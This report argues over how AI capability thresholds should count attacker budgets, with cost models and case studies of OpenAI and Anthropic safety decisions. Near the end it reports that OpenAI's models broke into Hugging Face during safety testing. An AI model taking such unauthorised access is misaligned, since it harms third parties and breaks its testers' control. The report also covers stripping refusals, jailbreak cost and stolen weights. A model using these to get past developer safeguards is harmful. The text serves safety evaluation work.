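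Some tasks cost much less than this. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave a set of hacking exercises to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In an earlier study, people given 2025 chatbots and up to eight hours had almost never solved the harder ones. The agent solved each exercise in less than an hour, for under $20 in total, with prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking. Nobody defended the target systems, so real break-ins would be harder. But for tasks like these exercises, the evaluator can set a novice's b* at $20 or $1,000 without changing the result.

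A subscription matters less if the same novice wants to make a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum points out that information alone may not overcome practical obstacles such as getting laboratory access or dangerous materials. A novice could afford thousands of answers from a model but might manage only a few laboratory attempts in a year. An evaluator can therefore set a high b* without assuming a rich attacker, and should limit the number of physical attempts instead.

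### A team with $3 million

In this invented example, a team has $3 million and spends $1 million each on staff, equipment and AI. It uses $400,000 of the AI money for tuning, which leaves $600,000 for inference. If it attacks 30 networks, b* is $20,000 per network, or 2,000 runs at $10 each. If it is developing a single weapon, b* is the full $600,000, or 60,000 runs.

The team can use 60,000 runs only if it can tell which ones worked. If a specialist has to check each result for $500, each attempt costs $510 and the money covers about 1,180 attempts. With a success rate of one in 1,000, the team's chance of at least one success drops from near certainty to about 69%. A b* stated only in tokens would not reflect this difference.

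At $3 an hour, $400,000 would rent more than 130,000 hours on a high-end chip for fine-tuning, over 16,000 times the computation used in the experiment with high-school exercises. A team with that budget is more likely to run short of expertise and training data than of computation. An evaluator who gives the imagined attacker $400,000 therefore also has to decide how well the attacker would spend it.

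### A model working for its developer

A developer's own research has no comparable cash limit. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At that rate, 1% of a year's spending would be about $400 million, enough for 40 million runs at $10 each.

A more useful limit is what the company would otherwise pay its staff. Suppose a researcher costs $1 million a year for 2,000 hours of work, so a 40-hour task costs $20,000. The earlier estimate for a task of this length was 60 to 90 million tokens, which would cost $12 to $18 at AISI's average price. Even if the model succeeded only once in 1,000 attempts, it would cost less than the researcher, provided a program could check the results.

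The calculation also has to include the cost of checking the model's work. If a researcher has to spend four hours reviewing each attempt, at a cost of $2,000, the model breaks even only at a success rate of about 10%. Under Anthropic's factor of 5, which would allow $100,000 for the task, it needs a success rate of about 2%. Tokens make up less than 1% of the cost in this example, so cheaper tokens would hardly affect whether the model crosses the threshold. A more reliable model or a good automatic check would have a much larger effect.

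Tuning is also easier to justify inside the company because the developer can use the tuned model so often. Spending $100 million to adapt a model for research adds only $100 per task over a million tasks. A lone attacker who spent the same amount and had ten targets would have to recover $10 million from each to break even.

### When human wages are a good yardstick

Wages are a suitable benchmark for automated research because a developer can hire people to do the same work. Once a model does that work for less, the developer has an ordinary business reason to run as many copies as it can use, which may speed up research. Erol and colleagues include this comparison in their measure, which takes the lower of the cheapest model's cost per correct answer and the cost of hiring a qualified expert. They estimate the cost of hiring from the expert's pay and the time the task takes.

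The comparison works only if an expert is willing to work for the attacker. A terrorist group could not hire a virologist at the usual salary. Suppose a specialist earns $200,000 a year, and a model can give a year's worth of equivalent help for $2 million. The model costs ten times as much, so a factor-of-5 rule would leave it below the threshold. But a group with $3 million could afford the model's help, and it might not find a specialist willing to help at any wage. For mass-casualty weapons, b* should therefore depend on the group's total resources, minus what it needs for materials and equipment.

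Ordinary cybercrime falls between research and weapons. Criminals trade tools and stolen access, so a company can compare a model's cost with market prices. It can sensibly ask whether AI makes a ransomware attack cheaper than the methods criminals already use. The comparison is less useful when the attacker is a state that wants to damage a particular power grid and doesn't need to make a profit.

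### How long a task stays too expensive

A b* set in dollars covers more tasks as prices fall. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about $0.30 per question in January 2025 to $0.0004 in less than 18 months.

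Suppose a task costs R times as much as b*. After t years at this rate, it costs R × b* / 13^t. Setting this equal to b* gives 13^t = R, so the waiting time is

t = ln(R) / ln(13)

A task that is ten times too expensive becomes affordable in about 0.9 years, one 100 times too expensive in 1.8 years, and one 1,000 times too expensive in 2.7 years. If inference made up almost the whole cost of an attack, one that now takes a crime syndicate's budget of $1 million would fit a lone professional's budget of $10,000 in less than two years.

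Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a newly reached performance level falls about 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. A tenfold gap would close in a little over six months at the initial rate and in about a year and a half at the later rate. An evaluator who has just seen a model's first, very expensive success should therefore expect a shorter wait than the 13-fold average implies.

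Other studies give very different rates of decline. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* implies a 64-fold fall per year on two coding benchmarks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a five- to tenfold fall per year. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) found that token prices fell 71% a year, holding capability and other features constant. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a fall of only about 40% a year, with a wide margin of error. The table shows how much the choice of rate matters.

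| What the estimate measures | Yearly fall | 10 times too expensive | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a given coding score | 64-fold | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |
| Cost of a given score in maths, science and games | 13-fold | 0.9 years | 1.8 years | 2.7 years |
| Price of a given benchmark level, low estimate | 5-fold | 1.4 years | 2.9 years | 4.3 years |
| Token prices at constant capability and features | 3.4-fold | 1.9 years | 3.7 years | 5.6 years |
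| List prices per token at constant capability | 1.7-fold | 4.5 years | 9.0 years | 13.5 years |

The two slowest estimates describe prices per token across the market. An attacker can choose the cheapest model that works, and pays for successes, not tokens:

cost per success = price per token × tokens per attempt / success rate

When the token price halves, the cost per success falls 16-fold if a new model also needs a quarter of the tokens per attempt and succeeds twice as often. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* predicts that better models will make break-ins cheaper by taking fewer steps per attempt and succeeding more often. The estimates of faster decline therefore fit an attacker's situation better.

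They are still uncertain. Zhu also looked at the price per completed task and could not establish any decline after adjusting for quality. The data covered only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch AI had found to be the cheapest for their performance, so Zhu's analysis doesn't refute the 13-fold figure, but it provides no independent support for it either.

For in-house research, the budget may grow while prices fall. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year. If the company let b* grow at the same rate, the ratio of a task's cost to the budget would fall 52-fold a year, and a task that costs 100 times the budget would become affordable in about 1.2 years instead of 1.8. A limit based on wages would grow more slowly.

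### Whether dangerous tasks get cheaper as fast

Nobody has published a price series for a dangerous task. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), the full report behind the 13-fold estimate, uses five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The estimate probably carries over best to hacking tasks that a model can do entirely on a computer and check for itself. Even there, a real attacker faces defenders, and no benchmark measures setbacks such as losing accounts or alerting the target.

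Costs outside the model limit how far the total can fall. Suppose an attack needs $950,000 of inference and $50,000 of other spending, and the attacker has $100,000. The inference cost has to fall 19-fold, which takes about 14 months if it falls 13-fold a year. If the other spending is $150,000, the attacker can't afford the attack even if inference becomes free. For a biological weapon, laboratory work could make up most of the cost, and cheaper tokens would then do little to bring forward the date when an attacker could afford one.

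The formula also requires that some model can already do the task at a known cost. If every attempt fails, R is unknown, and the formula can't be used to estimate a date. In the novice study, the harder exercises went from almost unsolvable with the chatbots of August 2025 to costing a few dollars with the agents of April 2026, mainly because the newer systems could do the work themselves. An evaluator who waited for a measured price to fall would have had no warning of this change.

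For hacking tasks that some model can already do, 13-fold a year is a reasonable planning figure, with 5-fold and 75-fold as slow and fast cases. For weapons that depend on physical work, these rates should apply only to the part of the budget that pays for AI.

### Margins and retest dates

A developer can prepare for falling prices by acting before a task becomes affordable. It could treat a threshold as crossed when the task costs less than m × b*, where m is a safety margin. If costs fall r-fold a year, and Δ is the time in years until the next test has taken place and any new safeguards are working, the margin should be at least

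m = r^Δ

If a developer tests every six months and needs three months to prepare safeguards, Δ is 0.75. The margin is about 7 if costs fall 13-fold a year, and about 26 if they fall 75-fold. Testing every three months shrinks the margins to about 3.6 and 8.7. A developer can therefore choose between testing often and acting earlier. Irregular also recommends a buffer for attackers with better agents or elicitation techniques. If attackers could do the task for a third of the testers' cost, the margin of 7 would become 21.

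Prices fall unevenly, so it is hard to predict from the date alone when they will drop. Zhu found that half of the total price change between January 2025 and July 2026 came in two months, when new models entered the market. The prices of existing models fell by only about 7% a year. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* also found that the prices of existing versions fell, by 14% a year. When it weighted versions by use, it instead found an 11% annual rise, because two popular models became more expensive after their launch offers ended.

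A task that is too expensive with one company's current model will probably become affordable with a different, newer model, which may be small and not advance the frontier at all. A policy that requires new tests only when a model is significantly more capable than its predecessors could miss a model that does the same dangerous task for a tenth of the price. A rule based on realistic costs should therefore require new tests when costs fall as well as when capability increases.

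Evaluators can do some of this checking without new runs. If they record the tokens used in each attempt and whether it succeeded, they can recalculate the cost per success whenever a price changes. Irregular suggests reporting token counts alongside dollar costs for this reason. New scaffolds and models still require new tests, since evaluators can't tell from old records how they would perform.

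### Models that a developer can't withdraw

A hosted model's margin only has to last until the developer can respond, but an open-weight model's margin has to last for as long as people might use the model. If the margin shrinks 13-fold a year, it would have to start at about 2,200-fold to last three years.

This is probably too high for a single open model, because much of the 13-fold fall comes from newer models replacing older ones. The cost of running a fixed set of weights depends on hardware and software. If that cost fell threefold a year (an invented rate), the margin for three years would be 27-fold. But outsiders can also fine-tune the model or build better scaffolds for it, so an estimate based on running costs alone would be too low.

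A developer might argue that a large margin is pointless if other models will soon do the same task for less, but this holds only if those models are also open. A newer hosted model may be cheaper, but its provider can refuse requests and ban users, so an attacker may still prefer the older open one. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* gives the developer's argument some support. It reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card lag the frontier by a year or less on several measures.

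If someone steals a hosted model's weights, the developer may no longer be able to withdraw the model. A developer that sets a small margin because it can shut a model down is therefore also relying on its own security. If it expects that a crime syndicate could steal the weights, it should use the longer period to calculate the margin and the thieves' tuning budget to set a*.

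## How elicitation effort figured in actual threshold decisions

Companies have rarely worked out an attacker's budget in this much detail before deciding whether a model had crossed a threshold. Most of the decisions below depended more on how the company handled inconclusive test results.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards that its policy required at ASL-3. It could no longer clearly rule out, as it had for every earlier model, that the model could give people with basic scientific training significant help in making a known weapon. Under its policy at the time, this was enough to require the safeguards, even though Anthropic had not concluded that the model could give such help.

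In one trial, Anthropic gave people up to two days to plan how to acquire biological weapons. Those who could use a version of Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 2.53 times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic had estimated that the risk would be acceptable if this factor was 2.8 or less. The factor would have reached that limit if the people using the model had scored 11% higher, and the trial was too small to measure such a difference reliably.

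When a result is this close, modest improvements in elicitation can change it. Anthropic's threshold assumed an attacker with up to a year, and a two-day trial can't measure how much people would gain from months of practice with the model. If Anthropic had counted only the measured result, Claude Opus 4 could have stayed at ASL-2, as the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did with an uplift factor of about 1.7. Under its rule for doubtful cases, Anthropic applied stronger safeguards without running a longer and more expensive trial.

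### The "pro" setting of GPT-5

OpenAI faced a similar decision about GPT-5 that August. Customers could run the reasoning version, gpt-5-thinking, in a "pro" setting that uses extra computation in parallel. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, called results from the ordinary setting "strong proxies" for the pro setting, and OpenAI did not repeat most safety tests there. OpenAI made an exception for biology because parallel computation could raise some scores and the model was already near the High threshold.

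OpenAI had no definitive evidence that gpt-5-thinking could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but described the model as close to having that ability. It applied the High safeguards anyway, both with and without parallel computation. Testing the model with parallel computation (the pro version) could therefore have changed the safeguards only if the results had suggested that the model was close to Critical, the level above High.

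A larger budget could have mattered more in cybersecurity, where OpenAI concluded that GPT-5 did not reach High. It ran 30 attempts at each of five simulated network attacks and reported pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. Without hints, gpt-5-thinking solved none of the five. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini solved one of them in two of its 30 attempts, which by the usual formula gives a pass@12 of about 65% for that attack. An earlier product, ChatGPT agent, had failed all 16 attempts at the same attack but succeeded once when OpenAI ran 30.

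OpenAI thought the smaller model probably did better because gpt-5-thinking typically made shorter runs. Some of the larger model's failures may therefore be due to stopping early rather than a lack of ability. The conclusion that GPT-5 was below the High threshold is still plausible, since neither model solved any of the other four attacks without hints.

SecureBio also found that a version of gpt-5-thinking that rarely refuses scored lower on a test about human pathogens (42.9%) than the version with its safety training (53.7%). Refusals were rare or absent on this kind of test, so removing them could hardly raise the score, and the extra training may have made the model somewhat less capable. The versions also came from different points in July, which could explain part of the gap. An evaluator who wants to measure the most a model can do should test both versions and use the higher score.

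### The dispute over GPT-5.4 Pro

The pro setting became controversial in March 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro. Mahajan and a co-author (2026), in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, objected that OpenAI had published a system card only for Thinking. They had noticed the gap by accident, after spending $6,000 to run a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking. Pro did considerably better, and they could find no published safety results for it.

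Mahajan and the co-author later corrected their post to say that OpenAI had released pro versions without separate cards since at least o3-pro, and that these were probably scaffolding that spent more computation on the Thinking model rather than separate models. They still argued that the best available system is meaningfully more capable on dangerous tasks than the model alone, and pointed out that OpenAI listed Pro as a separate model and charged much more for it.

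One commenter suggested that OpenAI probably reasons instead that if the Thinking model is safe even when a malicious user builds a scaffold around it, OpenAI's own scaffold shouldn't make it dangerous. A customer could also get fairly close to Pro by asking the Thinking model the same question many times and having a model choose the best answer.

This reasoning holds only if OpenAI's tests of the Thinking model allowed for such a scaffold. GPT-5.4 Pro cost $180 per million output tokens, 12 times as much as GPT-5.4. If that price roughly reflects the extra computation, a test with one ordinary attempt per task would fall well short of what Pro customers could get.

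Separate tests would probably not have changed the safeguards, though. OpenAI already treated the Thinking model as High in both biology and cybersecurity (*GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, 2026). Testing Pro could have changed the decision only if the results had pointed to Critical in one of those fields or to High in AI self-improvement, which OpenAI thought the Thinking model had no plausible chance of reaching. Mahajan and the co-author themselves considered catastrophic risks from GPT-5.4 Pro highly unlikely, largely because of OpenAI's other safeguards. Their objection is more convincing as a complaint about disclosure, because outsiders had no results to check that judgment against.

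### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

In 2026 OpenAI had to decide whether GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches this level by meeting either of two criteria, neither of which includes cost. It meets the first if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, and the second if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

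OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that, after a few days of preliminary tests and expert assessment, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded on September 1 that the model did meet the threshold, and the company began the release two days later. Doubt was again enough to trigger stronger protections, but this time OpenAI kept testing until it could settle the question.

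The table shows some results from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and the launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's previous leading model.

| Test | Stated budget | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | Five attempts per flaw | 100% | 78.5% |
| ExploitBench (June–August 2026): 20 newer flaws | 300 turns | 39.0% | 5.5% |
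| ExploitGym: 869 known flaws in various software | A token limit, no time limit | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| SRE-Bench: 262 programs to reverse engineer | One attempt | 88.0% | 55.9% |
| SRE-Bench | Four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |

Most of these tests start from a known flaw, but the threshold concerns unknown ones, so OpenAI's experts also tested Astra on a widely used browser and an operating system kernel. They used OpenAI's standard scaffold for coding agents at the "Ultra" effort setting, with web access and up to 64 subagents. The experts supervised the runs for safety but could not suggest ideas or directions.

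Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but that build lacked some of the protections in the public version. Adapting the attack to the public version took another 12 hours. In the other test, Astra gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

OpenAI gave no token count or cost for these runs. If all 64 subagents wrote 50 tokens a second (an invented rate) for the full 41 hours, they would produce about 470 million tokens, costing roughly $24,000 at Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens. The text they read would add to the cost, perhaps several times over. Even at $100,000, the browser attack would fit RAND's $1 million budget for a crime syndicate but not its $10,000 budget for a lone professional. A realistic-cost rule would have given the same result as OpenAI's decision if b* was the syndicate's budget, and possibly a different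 one if it was the lone professional's.

Astra did break into both targets, so under-elicitation can't undermine these successes. It can still affect the broader finding, because the threshold requires success against "many" hardened systems and the experts reported on two. Irregular tested Astra separately and reported less alarming results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none in the hardest category and did not succeed against any fully hardened target.

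The difference could be due to the targets or the effort. Irregular doesn't state its budgets in its public summary, so readers can't tell how much each contributed. If OpenAI had relied on Irregular's results alone, it would have had a weaker case for Critical, and Astra might have stayed at High.

OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards in the public product. *Path to Astra* says its results reflect the access available through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders, rather than the default configuration. The public version refuses to write working exploits. OpenAI therefore based the level on what the model could do and considered the safeguards when deciding whether it could release the model. A realistic-cost rule that included the cost of getting past those refusals might have put Astra below the threshold for many ordinary users.

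The same system card contains negative findings, which depend more on elicitation effort. In biology, OpenAI concluded that Astra reached High but not Critical. For the High tests, it calculated a second score that counts each refusal as a success. This changed one of the four results. Astra's score on questions about practical laboratory knowledge rose from 63%, below OpenAI's 80% mark, to 90%.

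OpenAI also ran three of the Critical biology tests on a version that rarely refuses. It did slightly better than the ordinary version on two tests and worse on the third, and neither version reached OpenAI's mark on any of them. Astra came closest on a fourth test, which involved predicting which variants of a virus shell would assemble. It scored 0.528 against a mark of 0.600. OpenAI described the tools available in these tests but gave no token budget, so readers can't judge whether a longer run might have closed that gap.

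OpenAI also concluded that Astra was below High in AI self-improvement. In one of the tests, Astra had five hours on a single high-end chip to improve a small language model, half the ten hours allowed in the full benchmark. A low score under that limit is weak evidence of what Astra could do for OpenAI's own researchers, who have far more time and computation.

### What OpenAI disclosed about its budgets

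OpenAI's disclosures are most useful where they include results at more than one budget. For ExploitGym, OpenAI plots the success rate against output tokens, although the accompanying text doesn't state the maximum. For SRE-Bench, it gives results for one attempt and for four.

GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of SRE-Bench tasks in a single attempt and 68.7% within four attempts. If it had the same chance of success on every task, four independent attempts would have solved about 96%. Most of its failures must therefore have been on tasks where it had little chance of success, so repeating attempts would add much less than one would expect from the single-attempt score.

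A limit can also make an older model look weaker than it is. In a footnote to the launch post, OpenAI explains that GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.5% on the newer ExploitBench was low because of the 300-turn limit, which customers using the highest setting wouldn't face. The model scored 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits, which reduces Astra's lead from about sevenfold to a little over threefold. If OpenAI had used the 5.5% in a threshold decision, it would have underestimated GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate by half.

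The scores in the launch post are the highest that each model reached at any effort setting. This is a sensible way to look for a model's maximum capability, but it doesn't show what the best result cost. OpenAI's Astra card does report one relative cost, an estimate by Irregular that a successful solution with Astra would cost about a third as much as one with GPT-5.6 Sol if both models had the same price per token. By that estimate, a task that cost three times b* with GPT-5.6 Sol would just fit within b* with Astra.

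OpenAI discloses less about fine-tuning. In the GPT-5 card, it lists custom further training among the methods it tried and gives removing refusals as its example. The corresponding passage about Astra mentions only scaffolding and prompting and describes no version tuned specifically for hacking, although OpenAI did use low-refusal versions of Astra for some biology tests. In all three cards, OpenAI warns that the results are a lower bound but doesn't estimate how much more the models could do.

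### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

In November 2026 Anthropic decided that it had met a threshold without finding that any current model had crossed it. The company applied the condition about an observed or expected doubling in the rate of AI progress.

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR, which could read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

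On November 10 Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 is dated one day earlier. In it, Anthropic said that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The statements are compatible because the system card is about a single model, while the filing is about where the company's research is heading. But if the policy had required an observed doubling, Anthropic would not have declared the threshold met on November 10.

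METR had published its own estimate five days before the filing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. They found that Anthropic's scores on a combined capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

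METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If that share applies to the extra 0.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. The policy doesn't require AI to explain the whole doubling, so this estimate supports the company's determination reasonably well, but it doesn't settle whether the pace had already doubled.

Elicitation affects the measured rate of progress, even though nobody has to choose a b* to observe it, because the index is built from test scores. If testers underestimate every model by the same amount, the error cancels out of the growth calculation, but uneven errors distort it. Suppose scores rose by 19 points in the 19 months before October 2025 and by 22.8 points in the following year. The rate would have risen from 1 to 1.9 points per month. If testers had underestimated the model at the boundary by just two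 points, the true rates would be about 1.11 and 1.73, so progress would have sped up by a factor of about 1.6 rather than 1.9.

Something like this may have happened. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. Its possible explanations included that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low and that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the data were analysed.

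The token budget could also affect the estimate, as it did for AISI's trend on cyber tasks. Researchers would have to retest older models with the same large budget as newer ones, or progress could appear to speed up partly because testers let newer models use more tokens.

Surveys of staff don't depend on a test budget, but they have other weaknesses. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that a survey about model use provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

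An expected doubling is even harder to check, because evaluators can't test models that don't exist yet. The forecast also depends on whether anything slows the research down. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which gives Anthropic's expectation some support.

Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted this evidence, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even full disclosure might not have settled whether the rate had doubled.

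## Triggering at any cost or at realistic cost: the arguments compared

In most of these decisions, doubt was enough to trigger safeguards, so the companies rarely had to say whether they would count a capability that only a very rich attacker could afford. That question is harder to avoid when crossing a threshold means a pause or very expensive security. Few people defend the any-cost rule outright. Its support comes mainly from researchers who want larger test budgets, though they usually don't ask for unlimited ones.

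### Arguments for the any-cost rule

One argument for triggering at any cost is that a developer that misses a dangerous capability may contribute to a catastrophe, while one that raises a false alarm loses time and money. Small test budgets make misses more likely, so on this argument a developer should judge a model by the most it can do, however much that costs to elicit. AISI has also warned that cheaper evaluations can lead developers and policymakers to underestimate models and can distort decisions about releasing them, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

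These premises justify accepting many false alarms to avoid one miss, but not an unlimited number. The any-cost rule treats a task that costs $300 the same as one that costs $300 million, although far fewer attackers could pay for the second. A developer that worries about misses could set a high b* instead, and how high depends on how much worse a miss would be than a false alarm.

The argument from irreversibility concerns models whose weights have left the developer's control. The developer can't recall the weights, and whoever has them can wait for cheaper computation and better tuning methods. A task that is very expensive today may become affordable when it is too late to add safeguards, so the developer should count it toward the threshold now. METR's recommended safety margin is a more limited response to the same problem.

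Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, replies that a thief still has to pay to run the model. If most of a capability's cost comes from inference, getting the weights for free saves relatively little for a thief who uses the model on a large scale. But Ord makes an exception for someone who needs help with only a few tasks, such as getting information about chemical or biological weapons. That person can spend heavily on each task, and inference scaling lets more models reach the necessary performance.

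A stolen model's advantage is also temporary. AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Hackers who stole a leading closed model might therefore have it only several months before they could download a comparable open one. This is a reason to project costs over a stated period instead of ignoring them. The short lead is less reassuring for a developer that plans to publish the leading open model itself.

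Cerruti argued in *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute* (May 2026) that evaluators should expect attackers to spend much more than a standard test does. Attackers can generate many versions of a prompt, use other models to improve their attacks, and adjust their spending as they go, and a large payoff can make this worthwhile. A supporter of the any-cost rule would conclude that if evaluators can't tell how much attackers will spend, evaluators shouldn't set a budget.

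Cerruti doesn't go that far, and recommends assessing risk at several levels of effort and stating which level each safety claim covers. The appeal to payoffs also implies a spending limit. A criminal with a 5% chance of extorting $2 million has no financial reason to spend more than $100,000. Attackers who don't want money may ignore this limit, but they can't spend more than they have. Uncertainty about budgets is therefore a good reason to raise b* but only a weak one to remove it.

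The last argument is that a realistic-cost threshold can be manipulated. A developer loses money when its model crosses a threshold, so it has an incentive to assume that attackers have little money. A rule that triggers at any cost removes that option. Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, gives evidence of this incentive in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions.

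However, a developer could also manipulate the any-cost rule, because it would still decide when to stop testing, which scaffold to use and how much to tune the model. Outsiders can see these choices less easily than a figure in a policy. The pressure Karnofsky describes also came from the consequences of crossing a threshold, which an any-cost rule would bring about sooner. And a company can rewrite either rule. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Having someone outside the company approve b* would address the incentive more directly than leaving b* out.

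### Arguments for the realistic-cost rule

A threshold is useful only if it separates models that need stronger safeguards from models that don't. Even a weak model may solve a hard task given enough attempts and a way to recognise success, and enough tuning turns it into a different model. Almost every model would then cross an any-cost threshold. For example, a model that succeeded once in a trillion attempts at $10 each would cross it, even though each success would cost $10 trillion on average. Ord describes a similar problem for laws based on training compute, where a model trained with 10^24 operations might match one trained with 10^27 by using 10,000 times as much inference.

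Ord also offers a reply to this argument, noting that current techniques often reach plateaus that no amount of extra computation can pass. All six models that McFadyen and colleagues tested on HealthBench levelled off within the usual budget. An any-cost rule could therefore still distinguish between models on some tasks if it held tuning fixed. But plateaus also depend on the method, and Ord expects companies to keep pushing them back, so there is no good reply to the argument if the rule allows unlimited tuning.

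Harm also depends on what attackers are willing to pay. If using a model costs more than another way of causing the same harm, they will usually choose the cheaper way, and the model adds little danger. A threshold meant to track danger should therefore include cost. *Risk Under Pressure* applies this reasoning to jailbreaks. Safety tests typically report how often attacks succeed within a fixed number of queries, but the computation that attacks require can vary by orders of magnitude, so the success rate alone isn't enough to judge whether an attack would be worth its cost.

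Relatedly, Ord argues that if a developer reaches human-level work by using 100 times as much inference, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies, and each copy may cost more than a human worker. He sees this as an advantage because policymakers and safety researchers could study such systems before they transform society. An any-cost rule that halted development at that point could cut short some of this research.

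This argument doesn't hold for people who have no cheaper way, such as terrorists who can't hire a virologist. It therefore works poorly for mass-casualty weapons, though it works well for automated research.

Karnofsky's main argument is that false alarms can undermine the cooperation that safety policies need from staff, executives and the public. Rules that impose large burdens for modest benefits can lead staff to follow only the letter of the policy and outsiders to turn against safety work as a whole. Triggering a pause before anyone can show that the danger is real would look like "crying wolf". In his view, developers should therefore avoid disruptive triggers based on remote dangers, and an any-cost rule would produce such triggers more often.

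He supports this with Anthropic's experience of its ASL-3 safeguards. More than nine months after activating them as a precaution, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-resourced randomised trial. Karnofsky calls this a "grey zone", in which a developer can show neither that the risk is low nor that it is high, and he expects it to last a long time.

The same episode also supports early triggers. Anthropic reported that it had put the safeguards in place at reasonable cost, and Karnofsky believes they made its models more resistant to jailbreaks, although he is unsure whether this justified all the effort. An early trigger can therefore be practical if the response it requires is not too burdensome. Anthropic also entered the grey zone under a policy that already assumed realistic attackers, so a realistic-cost rule wouldn't have kept it out.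 Karnofsky's argument is strongest when crossing a threshold requires a pause, or protection against the most capable states.

The remaining argument is that evaluators can test only finite budgets and methods they know about, so they can never show that a model is below an any-cost threshold. *We need a science of evals* uses MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, to illustrate this problem. Google's Gemini Ultra held the record on the exam, but a new prompting technique from Microsoft soon beat it narrowly. The earlier record was therefore not the limit of what existing models could do.

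A test can show that a model has crossed an any-cost threshold if the model reaches the required success rate at any budget, but it can't rule out a crossing at a higher budget. If a developer treats that doubt as a crossing, every model counts as having crossed. Otherwise, the result depends on when the evaluators stopped testing.

Larger tests have other drawbacks. Anthropic found that some laboratory studies of biological risk took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies ended. Testing can also cause harm. Axios reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety testing in July 2026. Longer runs could give models more opportunities for such behaviour unless evaluators isolate the models better.

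A realistic-cost rule doesn't fully solve the problem of unknown methods, since someone may discover a better prompt or scaffold that costs no more than the old one. But it does limit how much elicitation spending has to be considered, so evaluators can test above b*, leave a margin for better methods and reach a decision that later evidence could overturn.

### One model under three rules

Suppose a threshold covers taking control of a particular defended industrial plant's network at least half the time. The developer hosts the model and doesn't allow tuning, so a* is zero. Its policy assumes a lone professional who would spend $10,000 on one plant, which makes b* $10,000. Evaluators measure this invented capability curve:

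| Budget per plant | Success rate |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0% |
| $10,000 | 20% |
| $100,000 | 40% |
| $1 million | 60% |

The success rate rises by 20 percentage points for each tenfold increase in budget, so it reaches 50% at about $316,000. The model has crossed the threshold under the any-cost rule but not under the realistic-cost rule, because it succeeds only 20% of the time at $10,000.

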